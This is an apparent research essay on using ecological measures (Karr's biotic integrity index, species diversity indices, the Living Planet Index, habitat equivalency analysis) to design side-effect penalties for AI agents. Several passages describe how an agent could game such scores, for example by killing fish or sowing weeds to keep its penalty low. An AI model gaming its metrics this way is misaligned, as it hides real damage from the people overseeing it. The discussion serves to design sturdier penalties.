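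By 1986 people had used the index in about two dozen states and provinces. The EPA published national survey methods based on it in 1989 and extended them to invertebrates, and Ohio wrote minimum scores into its water quality standards in 1990. Karr (1996), in *Ecological Integrity and Ecological Health Are Not the Same*, considered this slow, since biological integrity had been a legal goal for nearly two decades before regulators began to apply it. He blamed the delay largely on the lack of a benchmark. The critical review *Assemblage based biomonitoring of freshwater ecosystem health via multimetric indices* notes that the worldwide spread of later versions has not always involved rigorous study designs.

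Karr's 1996 essay also distinguishes integrity from health. Integrity is a suitable goal for parks, reserves and many rivers. A wheat field or a city has lost its integrity, and Karr does not call for restoring it. The goal there is health, which he takes to mean that the use of the land should not degrade the site for future use or degrade places beyond it.

This distinction matters for a penalty because a heavily altered place has few points left to lose. The farmed stream in Indiana already scores 1, the lowest possible score, on six of the twelve measurements, so an agent working there could do a lot of harm without lowering any of those six. Karr's two tests would still apply, because a field that lost its integrity long ago can still lose soil.

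### A total that doesn't move

Suppose the stream in the wet meadow scores 44 before work on the footpath begins. Its intolerant species, which include the mottled sculpin and the southern redbelly dace, score 5. The number of fish and the number of sunfish species each score 3. The scores for the other nine measurements add up to 33, and none is below 3.

The agent clears the trees along the bank and lays a culvert that holds back a warm, weedy pool. Silt and heat kill all the intolerant fish, and their score falls from 5 to 1. The pool attracts new species of sunfish, and extra algae feed a larger number of fish, so both of those scores rise from 3 to 5. The total before the work was

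5 + 3 + 3 + 33 = 44

and afterwards it is

1 + 5 + 5 + 33 = 44

If the deviation measure d is the fall in the total score, the agent counts as having done no damage. Any agent that compares routes by total score will treat this one as harmless and choose it if it is quicker, even if the agent isn't trying to cheat.

An agent could also raise the score on purpose without improving the stream. Karr and his co-authors explain that the measurements depend on a stream's integrity and not the other way round, just as normal blood pressure is a sign of good health but does not constitute it. This one-way dependence makes the index useful to a surveyor but also leaves it open to Goodhart's law. If 30 of the 100 fish in a stretch are omnivores, the share of omnivores scores 3. An agent that nets 13 of them and throws them on the bank leaves 17 omnivores among 87 fish, which is just under 20 per cent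 and scores 5.

### Suter's objections and the replies

Glenn Suter, an American environmental scientist who later joined the EPA, published a critique of such indexes in 1993. He objected partly to the word "health", arguing that ecosystems don't have health because they are not organisms, as Soderlund (2013) reports in *Don't Take Your Ecosystem to a Doctor* after interviewing him. Rapport answered in *Ecosystem Health* that people can use the concept without believing that an ecosystem is an organism. Suter's objections to the arithmetic matter more for an impact penalty, and Simon and Lyons reply to them one by one.

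In the footpath total, high values of some measurements hid a low value of another, which Suter calls eclipsing. Simon and Lyons reply that each measurement still provides relevant information when biologists use the index properly. That is a good defence of the index as Karr intended it, with a trained person reading all twelve scores, but it doesn't apply when an agent's reward includes only the total.

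They give much the same answer to Suter's complaint that a low total gives no hint of its cause, which is that the separate scores do. In one set of streams, sewage from towns reduced the number of fish and altered the food web, while changes to the habitat affected darters most. A designer could record all twelve scores so that people checking on the agent could see what kind of damage it was doing.

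Another objection is that a single total puts all ecosystems on one scale, as though they all deteriorated in the same way. Simon and Lyons reply that different kinds of damage have a common effect: silt, lack of oxygen and toxic chemicals all reduce the number of sensitive species. If so, the index should give sensitive species more weight. Losing all of them lowers the total by at most 4 of the 48 points between the best and worst possible totals, no more than the penalty for a catch with too many hybrids.

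Suter also objected that the total has "nonsense units". He preferred to predict something real, such as whether a stream would still have trout after a disturbance. Simon and Lyons consider this too simple for a stream under several pressures at once, and add that the twelve ingredients are all real properties. But the objection is serious for anyone choosing the penalty weight β. A landowner can say how many extra days of work keeping trout in the stream is worth, but hardly anyone could value four index points without first asking which fish they stand for.

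Simon and Lyons's weakest reply to Suter concerns the green sunfish, a hardy species whose abundance lowers a stream's score. Suter pointed out that it may be more sensitive to some chemicals than the species classed as intolerant. Removing such a chemical could let green sunfish multiply, and the score would fall because the water had become cleaner. Simon and Lyons answer that biologists class the fish as tolerant because it increases in degraded streams. That is true on average, but it doesn't address Suter's case, in which an agent would lose reward for removing the chemical.

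Random variation is also a problem, because the total includes the errors of all twelve measurements. Studies in Ohio found that scores were stable at good sites and varied more at degraded ones. An agent working on a damaged stream would therefore get a noisier penalty and would need more surveys to learn which of its actions did harm.

The dispute lasted a long time. Suter told Soderlund that members of a review panel had disagreed about his paper only the year before, when it was almost twenty years old.

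### Letting the worst result decide

The European Union's Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, sorts the ecological status of rivers into five classes from high to bad. Biologists compare several elements of a river, including its fish, invertebrates and plants, with reference conditions for that type of river. The lowest result sets the class, a rule known as "one out, all out", so good results for plants can't make up for bad results for fish. This avoids eclipsing between elements, but a composite index for one element, such as fish, can still hide a loss within it.

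If the footpath agent's twelve measurements followed this rule, the stream would score 3 before the work and 1 afterwards, and the two improvements would not affect the score.

The cost is a large number of false alarms. Suppose that a river is healthy and that each element has a 5 per cent chance of failing through bad luck in sampling. With ten independent elements, the chance that at least one fails is

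1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

so four healthy rivers in ten would fail. With four elements the figure is about 19 per cent. Errors in the same river often occur together, perhaps because of one unusual summer, and this makes the true figure lower. It still rises with every element added, so a regulator who monitors a river more thoroughly is more likely to fail it wrongly.

False alarms may matter less to an agent than to a regulator, who might spend millions repairing a healthy river. If a false alarm is equally likely on every route across the meadow, it lowers the expected score of every route by about the same amount, so the agent's choice stays the same. But an agent that learns from only a few surveys could mistake a chance false alarm for the effect of a particular route.

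The rule also ignores damage to any element except the worst. If a river's fish are already in poor condition, its invertebrates can decline from good to poor without changing the river's class. In a 2015 case about deepening the river Weser in Germany, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a river deteriorates as soon as any one element drops by a class, even if the overall class stays the same. If the element is already in the lowest class, any further decline counts as deterioration.

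A designer could write a similar rule as

d = Σᵢ max(bᵢ − sᵢ, 0)

where bᵢ is the score of measurement i in the baseline and sᵢ is its actual score. Only losses count, as in relative reachability, so a gain in sunfish can't cancel the loss of the sculpin. The footpath's damage comes to 4 points instead of zero. The formula still uses Karr's three grades, so it would miss a decline within a grade or below the lowest one. The Court's second point suggests using the measurements themselves wherever a score has already reached 1.

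Counting only losses brings back some of the noise, because lucky errors no longer cancel unlucky ones. If each of the twelve measurements has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly dropping one grade, an agent that did nothing at all would have an average penalty of

12 × 0.05 × 2 = 1.2 points

That is small compared with the loss of the sculpin, and repeated surveys would reduce it further. Of the three rules, this one seems best suited to a side-effect penalty.

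Any rule for combining measurements involves a value judgment. *From Metaphors to Formalism*, Fock and Kraus's study of assessments of European seas, classes the choice of rule as a normative setting, along with the choice of indicators and targets. Adding the scores implies that a gain in one thing can make up for a loss in another, while a worst-element rule, which takes the lowest score as the overall result, implies that it never can.

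### The stream without people

These scores all depend on the reference condition, which Simon and Lyons describe two ways to set. Biologists can use a few of the sites that people have disturbed least as the standard. Where no such sites remain, they can survey many ordinary ones and take the best value found for each measurement, even if the values come from different streams. To set the standard for the number of species, they usually plot that number against stream size and draw a line that about 5 per cent of the sites exceed.

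The second method always produces a standard, but the standard falls as the region's streams degrade. If every stream in a county has lost its sculpins, the best remaining stream has none, and their absence no longer lowers any stream's score. Karr found in 1981 that excellent fish communities were already difficult or impossible to find in many parts of North America.

A more basic objection is that the ideal leaves people out. *Metrics in biodiversity conservation and the value-free ideal* (Bocchi, 2024) argues that the usual conservation metrics look neutral but rest on three value judgments: that people are separate from nature, that a landscape without people is best, and that the diversity worth protecting excludes human cultures. Bocchi finds the second judgment in conservationists' baselines, which often describe pre-industrial conditions. Costanza (2012) likewise observes that the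 default aim of ecosystem management has often been a past state with little or no human influence.

Bocchi's case rests partly on the fact that people in the Amazon domesticated plants long before Europeans arrived, and that their choices still influence which trees grow there. The forest that conservationists want to save is therefore partly a human product, and its condition before people came would be the wrong standard for it.

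Bocchi also describes a dispute over a world map of priorities for restoring ecosystems, which Bernardo Strassburg and colleagues published in 2020. They ranked land by the extinctions that restoration would prevent, the carbon it would store and what it would cost. Critics led by Forrest Fleischman objected that many of the highest-ranked areas were home to indigenous people, and that the map left out their food supply and rights. Strassburg's team replied that it was clear whether each of their three variables should raise or lower a place's priority, since preventing extinctions is good and costs are bad, but that deciding this for a social factor could be arbitrary. Bocchi answers that choosing those three variables was itself a value judgment.

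Strassburg's team had identified a real difficulty, because a penalty must also specify which direction of change counts as harm. But leaving a factor out means choosing to give it a weight of zero, and in this case that choice is hard to defend to the people living on the land.

Karr's index is less open to the charge of false neutrality, because he and his co-authors state that all measures of water quality involve subjective judgment. But the charge about people applies in full, since the index's top class is for streams that match the best situations without human influence.

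An undisturbed reference could mislead an agent working in the wet meadow. Many European meadows would gradually turn into scrub and then woodland if farmers stopped mowing or grazing them. If the reference condition is that woodland, mowing counts as damage. An agent whose footpath cut the farmer off from half the meadow would then get a higher score as bushes replaced the orchids. A designer can avoid this by choosing well-managed hay meadows as the reference, but has to know that farming is part of that condition and say so.

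Bocchi would also add measures of human well-being and culture, with human rights taking priority over the ecological measures. She cites a 2018 study by Gruber and colleagues in which conservation projects in Costa Rica, the Mekong valley and the Congo basin looked less successful once the assessment included social, cultural and political factors. For the footpath, the assessment might include whether the farmer can still reach the hay.

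### A reference for a home, an office or a database

Many AI agents will work in places that have no undisturbed version, such as homes and databases, which exist only because of people. So a designer needs another standard for comparison, and each of the obvious candidates has a flaw.

One possible baseline is a sample of similar places whose owners consider them in good order, the closest equivalent to Karr's little-disturbed streams. Streams of the same size in the same region have similar fish, but two flats in the same building may have little in common. An agent that compared a flat with its tidy neighbours might count a stack of old newspapers as a defect, even though the owner is keeping them for a reason.

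The home's own history is a better guide. Over a year, the number of dirty dishes rises and falls while the sofa hardly moves, so an agent could learn a normal range for each, much as ecologists do for a meadow that floods. It could then recognize a sofa in the garden as abnormal, but not a single missing letter, even if that letter was a will. The ranges also become outdated whenever people change how they live. After the birth of a child, for example, an agent that held the family to its old habits would be a nuisance.

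Engineers already call a database's written rules "integrity constraints". One might require every order to belong to an existing customer. Such rules can catch broken links between records, but an agent could set every customer's balance to zero without violating any of them.

Karr's two tests for farms and cities fit these places better than his index does, because he meant them for land that people use and keep changing. For a database, the first test is whether people can still use it for everything they need, and the second is whether the change has harmed other systems that use its data. Zeroed balances would fail the first test because people could no longer use the database to send invoices.

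These tests need a list of uses, which only the office staff can supply. Each use, such as sending invoices or finding an order in the warehouse, could be measured separately, with losses counted one by one as for the fish. Backups would show the database's earlier state exactly, but nobody can recover the exact earlier state of a stream that farmers straightened a century ago. When the staff no longer need a monthly report, they can take it off the list, and the agent may then delete it.

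## Species counts, diversity indices and the Living Planet Index

Many conservation rules rely on the number of species in a place, a simpler measure than Karr's index. Fletcher, Green and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation* that it is the most common metric in offset policies across 108 countries, apart from metrics that score the habitat itself. A species count is cheap and easy to explain, but neither it nor its usual refinements take account of which species are present. The Living Planet Index, a widely reported measure of the world's wildlife, tracks the sizes of animal populations instead, but it can fall when surveyors miscount animals whose numbers haven't changed.

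### From species counts to Hill numbers

Species richness is the number of species in a place or a sample. A species with one plant adds as much to it as a species with a thousand. Two other indices take abundance into account. If pᵢ is the share of all individuals that belong to species i, the Shannon index is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and measures how hard it is to guess the species of a plant picked at random. The Simpson index is Σᵢ pᵢ², the chance that two plants picked at random belong to the same species.

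These indices have different units, and the Simpson index falls as diversity rises. In 1973 the ecologist Mark Hill put all three measures on one scale with what people now call Hill numbers:

D_q = (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

A higher q gives more weight to common species. When q is 0, D is species richness, and when q is 2, D is one divided by the Simpson index. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but it tends to e^H as q approaches 1. Each Hill number is the number of equally common species that would be as diverse as the actual mixture.

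Suppose a botanist records 1,000 plants from 20 species in the wet meadow. Ten common species have 90 plants each, and ten scarce natives have 10 each. Silt from the footpath works then kills all the scarce natives. Later, ten common weed species move in, with 10 plants each. The table compares the meadow just after the scarce natives die with the meadow after the weeds arrive.

| Measure | Before the works | Natives gone | Weeds in their place |
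|---|---|---|---|
| Richness (q = 0) | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| From the Shannon index (q = 1) | 13.8 | 10 | 13.8 |
| From the Simpson index (q = 2) | 12.2 | 10 | 12.2 |

The weeds bring every measure back to where it started, because the formulas use each species' share but not its identity. If the deviation measure d is the fall in any of these numbers, an agent could avoid the penalty by scattering weed seed over the bare soil.

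### Adding similarity between species

In 2012 Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold published a version of the Hill numbers that takes account of how alike the species are. The user supplies a similarity Zᵢⱼ for each pair of species, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The diversity is then

D_q = (Σᵢ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)), with (Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

The term (Zp)ᵢ is the average similarity between species i and a plant picked at random, so it is high for a species with many close equivalents nearby. If the species are completely unlike one another, the formula gives the ordinary Hill numbers.

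Suppose that each weed in the meadow closely resembles one of the ten common plants, with a similarity of 0.8, and that all other pairs have a similarity of 0. Then (Zp)ᵢ is 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.098 for a common plant and 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.082 for a weed. For q = 0,

D₀ = 10 × 0.09/0.098 + 10 × 0.01/0.082 ≈ 10.4

The diversity has fallen from 20 to about 10, so this measure detects the replacement.

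The opposite can also happen. Suppose the ten scarce natives were all orchids, with a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and the ten weeds came from ten unrelated families. The meadow's diversity would be only about 11.2 before the works, because the ten orchids together add little more than one species would. It would rise to 20 when the weeds replaced them. The measure increases with variety, but people may want the orchids for other reasons.

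The measure also needs a lot of information. A designer has to supply 190 pairwise similarities for 20 species, and 435 once the ten weeds are included. The designer also has to decide whether similarity means shared ancestry, genes or traits. Fletcher and colleagues report that diversity measures based on traits track species trends poorly. Measures based on ancestry are rare in some fields. *Accounting for biodiversity impacts of consumption and production* (Avila-Ortega, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 154 works on the harm that goods do to nature through their supply chains, and none of them focused on ancestry.

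A simpler way to detect replacement is to compare the two lists of species. Sørensen's index divides twice the number of shared species by the sum of the two totals. The meadow has ten of its original species left, so the index is 2 × 10/(20 + 20) = 0.5, where 1 would mean no change. But it would also be 0.5 if a restoration project had replaced ten weeds with ten orchids. To penalize only the harmful change, a designer has to say which species matter.

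### Steady counts and changing species

Real surveys show the same pattern as the meadow. In 2014 Maria Dornelas and colleagues analysed 100 series of surveys from around the world and found no systematic loss of local diversity, although the mix of species had changed more than expected by chance. In 2013 Mark Vellend and colleagues pooled studies of plants worldwide and found no net change in local species richness.

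Fletcher and colleagues doubt that steady species richness means nature is not in decline, because richness responds faster to gains than to losses. One seedling of a new species raises it at once, but a population of 500 orchids can shrink to a single plant without lowering it. Richness can therefore stay level or rise while most species are declining. Studies that measure abundance instead often find local declines.

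They also object that richness depends heavily on how people survey, since they find more species when they search for longer or cover a larger plot. Statistical models can correct for missed species, but they estimate the rare ones partly from data on common ones, which often live differently. Analysts are therefore often advised to leave out rare species, although conservationists tend to worry about these most. An agent that did its own surveys could raise the count just by searching harder after the works than before.

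Another objection is that richness ignores which species are present. Fletcher and colleagues reanalysed 33 years of bird surveys on an abandoned farm in northeast England, where the aim was to let woodland return. Woodland birds increased in both species and numbers, so the project was succeeding. But total richness fell because farmland birds left. The Hill number based on the Shannon index also fell, while the one based on the Simpson index rose slightly. A penalty on lost richness would have discouraged an agent from letting the woodland return, even though that was the aim.

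Richness also doesn't measure whether a species will last. In Costa Rica, farmland managed with wildlife in mind can have many bird species, yet they are often less likely to breed there than in nearby protected areas. Relying on richness can also mislead a planner into favouring low-yield farming. On 25 one-kilometre squares in Ghana, bird richness fell steeply as farms produced more food, but low-yield farms need more land to grow the same amount of food. Fletcher and colleagues estimate that meeting the region's food needs with low-yield farms would leave almost half the bird species with less than half the population they would have without farming. High-yield farming on less land, with forest on the rest, would leave no species in that position.

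The Ghana case shows the problem with measuring damage only where the agent works. An agent that chose between farming methods by counting birds in the fields would choose the method that was worse for the region's birds. Fletcher and colleagues recommend recording the abundance of each species, if possible relative to a reference such as undisturbed habitat. An impact penalty would use its baseline as that reference.

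### How the Living Planet Index works

The Living Planet Index is based on the abundance of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. The conservation organization WWF developed it in 1997 with the World Conservation Monitoring Centre, and the Zoological Society of London now manages it with WWF. Governments use it as one indicator for their international biodiversity goals.

ZSL's researchers collect counts of animal populations, each made up of the animals of one species monitored in one place. For each population, they calculate the ratio of each year's size to the previous year's, estimating sizes for years without counts. They average these ratios using the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers), first across the populations of a species, then across species, animal groups and regions, and finally across land, fresh water and sea. The index starts at 1 in 1970,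 and each later value is the previous year's value multiplied by the current year's average ratio.

Suppose a meadow and its pond have three monitored populations. The newts fall from 50 to 5, the frogs grow from 1,000 to 1,300, and the voles grow from 500 to 600. The ratios are 0.1, 1.3 and 1.2, so with equal weights the index is

(0.1 × 1.3 × 1.2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.54

This is a decline of 46 per cent, although two of the three populations grew and the total number of animals rose by 23 per cent.

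Ratios let researchers combine populations counted in different ways, such as by nests or by animals per hectare. A geometric mean also treats a halving and a doubling as equal and opposite changes. *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* gives the further reason that numbers fall before a species goes extinct, so the index can act as an early warning.

According to WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026*, the Living Planet Index fell by 73 per cent between 1970 and 2022. Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* that this doesn't mean the world has lost 73 per cent of its animals or that 73 per cent of species are declining. Of the 35,803 populations in the index, 50 per cent were declining, 43 per cent were increasing and 7 per cent were stable. The average also hides details a conservationist would need. Our World in Data gives the example of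 the black rhino, whose population has fallen by 96 per cent in Tanzania but increased in Botswana.

The estimated decline depends heavily on how researchers weight the data. Most monitoring takes place in richer countries, so since 2014 the global index has given more weight to regions and animal groups with more species. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) reports that this raised the estimated decline between 1970 and 2012 from 20 per cent to 58 per cent. The weights make the index more representative of the world's vertebrates, but they also give much influence to tropical regions with few surveys.

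### A few extreme populations

Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020), in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, asked whether the average reflected widespread decline or a few collapses. They used an earlier version of the data, with 14,700 populations and an average decline of more than 50 per cent. Removing the 354 populations that had declined most, 2.4 per cent of the total, turned the average decline into a slight increase. Removing the fastest-growing 2.4 per cent instead deepened the decline to 71 per cent.

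They then divided the data into 57 combinations of region, habitat and animal group, and used a statistical model to separate extreme trends from typical ones. Extreme declines made up about 1 per cent of populations and extreme increases about 0.4 per cent. The other 98.6 per cent showed no overall global trend, although three of the 57 combinations, all in the Indo-Pacific, were clearly declining. Most of the extreme trends came from populations with few counts. Leaving out every population with fewer than ten counts removed nearly all the extreme clusters, but also 52 per cent of the data.

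Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues (2022) replied in *Do not downplay biodiversity loss* that the same method would fail to detect global warming. The method uses year-to-year changes, which in temperature records are large enough to hide the slow rise. This objection is a good reason to doubt that typical populations are stable, but it doesn't affect the simpler finding that removing 354 populations reversed the average trend.

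ZSL responds that removing only the worst declines is bound to raise the average. When its researchers removed the most extreme 10 per cent of trends in each direction, the decline went from 73 to 61 per cent (Deinet, Marconi and colleagues, 2024, *LPR 2024 Technical Supplement*). They keep extreme populations in the published index because the data are valid and often come from poorly studied places, but they exclude single populations that noticeably shift a global or regional trend.

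### When noise looks like decline

Random changes can also lower the index. Suppose two populations each have 50 animals, and one grows to 60 while the other shrinks to 40. The total is still 100, but the ratios of new to old size are 1.2 and 0.8, and their geometric mean is about 0.98. In 2021 Falko Buschke and colleagues simulated sets of 500 populations that gained or lost animals at random for 50 years. The average population size stayed the same, but the index fell by as much as 8 per cent.

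They also shuffled the order of each population's changes in the real data, keeping its first and last sizes the same. The shuffled data gave an average decline of about 54 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the original order. They attributed the gap mainly to the curves that the index's method fits through uneven data, and concluded that random fluctuation exaggerated the decline but could not explain most of it.

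Talis and Lynch, in *Capturing stochasticity properly is key to understanding the nuances*, disputed the simulation because real populations may fluctuate by proportions more often than by fixed numbers. A population might grow by a quarter in a good year and shrink by a fifth in a bad one, and those changes cancel in a geometric mean. Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, agreed and added that many of the simulated populations drifted towards extinction, so a falling index was the correct result.

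But they found that counting errors cause a similar problem. In a stable population of three animals, one pair of surveys might find three and then five, and another three and then one. The errors are equal and opposite, but the ratios are 5/3 and 1/3, and their geometric mean is about 0.75, so the index falls by a quarter although the population has not changed. The index smooths out such errors only for populations with at least six counts, and many have just two. Leaving out those with two counts reduced the estimated global decline by 14.3 per cent.

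Zeros have a larger effect. The ratio between two years is meaningless if the population is zero in either one, so ZSL adds 1 per cent of the population's average size to every count in its series. A fall to zero then looks like roughly a hundredfold decline. Zeros are more common at the end of a series than at the start, since people rarely begin monitoring a place with no animals. When Toszogyova and colleagues treated the zeros as missing, the index ended at 51.9 per cent of its 1970 level instead of 32.7 per cent.

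An early error in the Living Planet Index can affect every later value, because each year's value is the previous year's value multiplied by the estimated change since then. In one version of the data, a single declining population of adders, with four counts from 1974 to 1977, represented all the reptiles and amphibians of Europe and northern Asia in those years. The region's index on land ended at 0.83, a decline, when the adders were included, and at 1.72, a large increase, when they were left out.

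ZSL's team (McRae, Marconi and colleagues) replied in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*. They had excluded the adders from the published index since 2020. The published method also limits any change between two years to a factor of ten, and the critics had switched this limit off. Some of the zeros are real local extinctions, and an index without them would miss the worst losses.

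Their strongest point is that excluding populations with few counts would leave an index that mostly describes places where wildlife has recently done better. Applying the critics' recommendations removed 79 per cent of the land populations from Central and South America, but only 18 per cent of those from Europe and northern Asia. The recommendations would also exclude evidence of declines in 42 African birds of prey whose records have only two counts. ZSL is keeping its method while it tests alternatives.

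Neither side can show how far the index is from the truth, because nobody has a complete count of the world's vertebrates to compare it with. Toszogyova and colleagues accept that their corrected version could still be too high or too low. The direction of the trend is better supported than its size, since the Red List Index, which tracks extinction risk, also shows that nature is declining.

### Population ratios in a penalty

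Leung and colleagues treated the index's sensitivity to a few collapses as a weakness, but a side-effect penalty ought to react when one species collapses. Suppose the footpath reduces one of the meadow's 20 plant species to 1 per cent of its former number and leaves the others unchanged. The geometric mean is

0.01^(1/20) ≈ 0.79

so the penalty would register a fall of 21 per cent. To cancel it, the other 19 species would each have to grow by about 27 per cent. With an ordinary average of the ratios, growth of about 5 per cent would be enough.

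A geometric mean still allows replacement, though. A weed that spreads from one plant to 100 has a ratio of 100, which cancels the loss completely. ZSL has left non-native species out of the global index since 2024, and a designer could do the same, but a common native plant could spread just as fast. It is safer to count only losses, as with the fish:

d = (1/n) · Σᵢ max(ln(bᵢ/sᵢ), 0)

Here n is the number of species on the designer's list, bᵢ is the baseline abundance of species i, and sᵢ is its actual abundance. Weeds not on the list have no effect.

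The logarithm keeps the penalty for each further halving from shrinking. If the penalty were simply the fall in the index, halving every population would add 0.5 to it, and halving them all again would add only 0.25. With logarithms, each halving adds the same amount. Deinet and colleagues switched to a logarithmic scale in the 2024 report for a related reason, because an ordinary graph made the decline appear to level off.

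As with the fish scores, counting only losses makes the effect of noise worse. In the example of the three animals, the two errors partly cancel in the geometric mean and leave a false penalty of 0.29, which rises to 0.55 if only losses count. One remedy is to add up repeated counts of the same species before dividing. The later surveys found five and one, and the earlier ones found three and three, so both totals are six, the ratio is 1 and the false penalty disappears. Adding up counts across different species would be a mistake, because the common ones would hide the loss of the rare ones.

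The designer could also subtract the average penalty recorded at a control site. Comparing the final state with the baseline, instead of multiplying yearly changes, would keep one bad early count from affecting every later score.

A designer would still have to decide how to handle counts of zero. ZSL's limit of a factor of ten reduces false alarms, but in a penalty it would mean that an agent that had killed nine-tenths of the orchids could kill the rest with no further penalty. Adding a small constant to the counts avoids this, but the penalty for a local extinction then depends heavily on the constant. If 100 orchids fall to none, adding 1 to both counts makes the logarithm ln(101/1) ≈ 4.6, while adding 0.1 makes it ln(100.1/0.1) ≈ 6.9. The designer should therefore choose the constant as carefully as the penalty weight, and have someone search again for the species before the agent is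 penalized for its extinction.

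## Natural resource damage assessment: what a polluter owes after a spill

The measures of fish and wildlife described so far record how much a place has changed, but not how long the change lasts. A meadow that will recover in ten years and one that never will can have the same score the day after the damage. In the United States, government agencies use a procedure called natural resource damage assessment to work out what a polluter owes for harming public land, water or wildlife, and this procedure also accounts for how long the harm lasts. Agencies use it after the harm has happened, whereas an agent choosing its next action can still avoid the harm.

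### Restoration, interim loss and fines

Several US laws allow claims for such harm. The most complete is the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska. Jones and DiPinto (2018) explain in *The role of ecosystem services in USA natural resource liability litigation* that the president, state governors and tribal nations appoint officials as trustees to make claims on the public's behalf. DiPinto works for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the trustee for coasts and seas.

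The trustees compare the damaged place with its baseline, which NOAA's *Scaling Compensatory Restoration Actions* (1997) defines as the condition it would have been in without the incident. The inaction baseline in the AI penalties is the same idea, applied to an agent's actions instead of a spill. If a marsh was already eroding before the oil arrived, the trustees compare its condition with how eroded it would have been without the oil.

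The polluter owes three things. The first is primary restoration, which means returning the place to its baseline, for example by replanting an oiled marsh. The second is compensation for the interim loss, the services that the public and the rest of nature go without until the place recovers, such as a marsh's sheltering of young fish and filtering of water. The third is the reasonable cost of the assessment. If the trustees let the marsh recover by itself, primary restoration costs little but the interim loss is larger.

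A fine punishes the polluter and discourages others, while damages are meant to leave the public as well off as if the spill had not happened. The trustees must spend the damages on restoration, except for the part that pays for the assessment.

In the Exxon Valdez case, Alaska estimated the public's loss with a survey that asked people what protecting the coast was worth to them. Such surveys were costly and fiercely disputed, so in its 1996 regulations NOAA switched to measuring compensation by the amount of restoration needed rather than by a sum of money. Trustees then don't have to put a price on a damaged marsh, but they still have to decide how much restored marsh would make up for it.

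### Working out the meadow's loss

Trustees usually answer that question with habitat equivalency analysis, which NOAA first used in the early 1990s after ships ran aground on coral and seagrass in the Florida Keys. NOAA's *Habitat Equivalency Analysis* (1995) sets out the algebra. In simplified form, the area of replacement habitat that the polluter owes is

P = A · [Σₜ Lₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ] / [Σₜ Gₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ]

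A is the damaged area and Lₜ is the share of its baseline services missing in year t. Gₜ is the services each hectare of the replacement project gains in year t, as a share of the same baseline. The discount rate r reduces the weight of later years, on the assumption that people would rather have a marsh now than later. NOAA recommends about 3 per cent, which makes a loss next year count for about 97 per cent of the same loss today.

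Suppose the footpath works destroy all the services of half a hectare of the wet meadow, and a tenth of them return each year. Taking the condition at the start of each year, the loss is

0.5 × (1 + 0.9/1.03 + 0.8/1.03² + … + 0.1/1.03⁹) ≈ 2.5 hectare-years

Without discounting it would be 2.75. NOAA averages the condition at the start and end of each year, which would give about 2.3.

To make up for the loss, the builder could block the ditches in a drained field nearby. Suppose the field's services rise by a tenth of the meadow's normal level each year for five years, then stay at the improved level permanently. At 3 per cent, each hectare of field gains 15.7 discounted hectare-years, so the builder owes 2.52/15.7 ≈ 0.16 hectares. This is less than a third of the damaged area because the damage lasts ten years and the improvement is permanent. If the benefit stopped after 30 years, the builder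 would owe about 0.28 hectares.

The table repeats the calculation for a permanent improvement at other discount rates.

| Discount rate | Meadow's loss (hectare-years) | Gain per hectare of field (hectare-years) | Area owed (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.67 | 49.0 | 0.05 |
| 3% | 2.52 | 15.7 | 0.16 |
| 7% | 2.27 | 6.3 | 0.36 |

The discount rate has little effect on the loss, which ends within ten years, but a large effect on the gain, which is permanent. Without discounting, the gain would be infinite, so even a tiny patch of improved field would make up for any temporary loss.

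NOAA's example is a hypothetical spill over 20 acres of marsh. The number of grass shrimp falls by half, from which the trustees infer that the marsh has lost half its services. The marsh starts to recover two years later and takes another eight years to recover fully. The total loss is 55.1 acre-years, and each acre of new marsh provides a gain of 21.0 acre-years, so the polluter owes 2.62 acres of new marsh.

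A related method, resource equivalency analysis, measures losses in animals instead of land. NOAA's web guide *Habitat Equivalency Analysis* describes a spill that kills many ducks. The trustees use the birds' life expectancy and breeding rate to estimate the "lost duck-years", then design a habitat project large enough to replace them.

### Deepwater Horizon

The largest assessment so far followed the blowout at the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010. About 134 million gallons of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico, and some of it reached more than 1,300 miles of shoreline. On 4 April 2016 a court approved a $20 billion settlement with the oil company BP, according to Abt Associates' *Abt Researchers Contribute to Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Damage Assessment*. (Abt, a consultancy, had worked for the trustees.)

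Up to $8.8 billion of this was for natural resources. The Deepwater Horizon Trustees divide that sum into $1 billion that BP had already committed to early restoration, $7.1 billion over at least 15 years from 2017, and up to $700 million for damage not yet known. The consent decree, *United States v. BP Exploration & Production*, lists civil penalties as a separate claim. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Gulf Coast Restoration*, about $5.3 billion in Clean Water Act penalties goes through its own process.

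Habitat equivalency played a limited part in this. BP agreed to pay for early restoration before the trustees had finished measuring the damage, so the two sides needed a way to credit each project against the final bill, as the Environmental Law Institute explains. For a new marsh at Lake Hermitage in Louisiana, the Deepwater Horizon Trustees used equivalency analysis to estimate the gain in discounted acre-years. BP could use this credit only to offset damage to the same type of marsh in the same river basin.

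For lost recreation, the trustees counted the days people would otherwise have spent at the coast and put a money value on them. For the Gulf as a whole, the Deepwater Horizon Trustees' *Final Programmatic Damage Assessment and Restoration Plan* (2016) describes an "ecosystem-level injury" affecting so many linked habitats and species that it called for a single integrated restoration plan. The $8.8 billion came from negotiations over the cost of that plan, not from a single formula.

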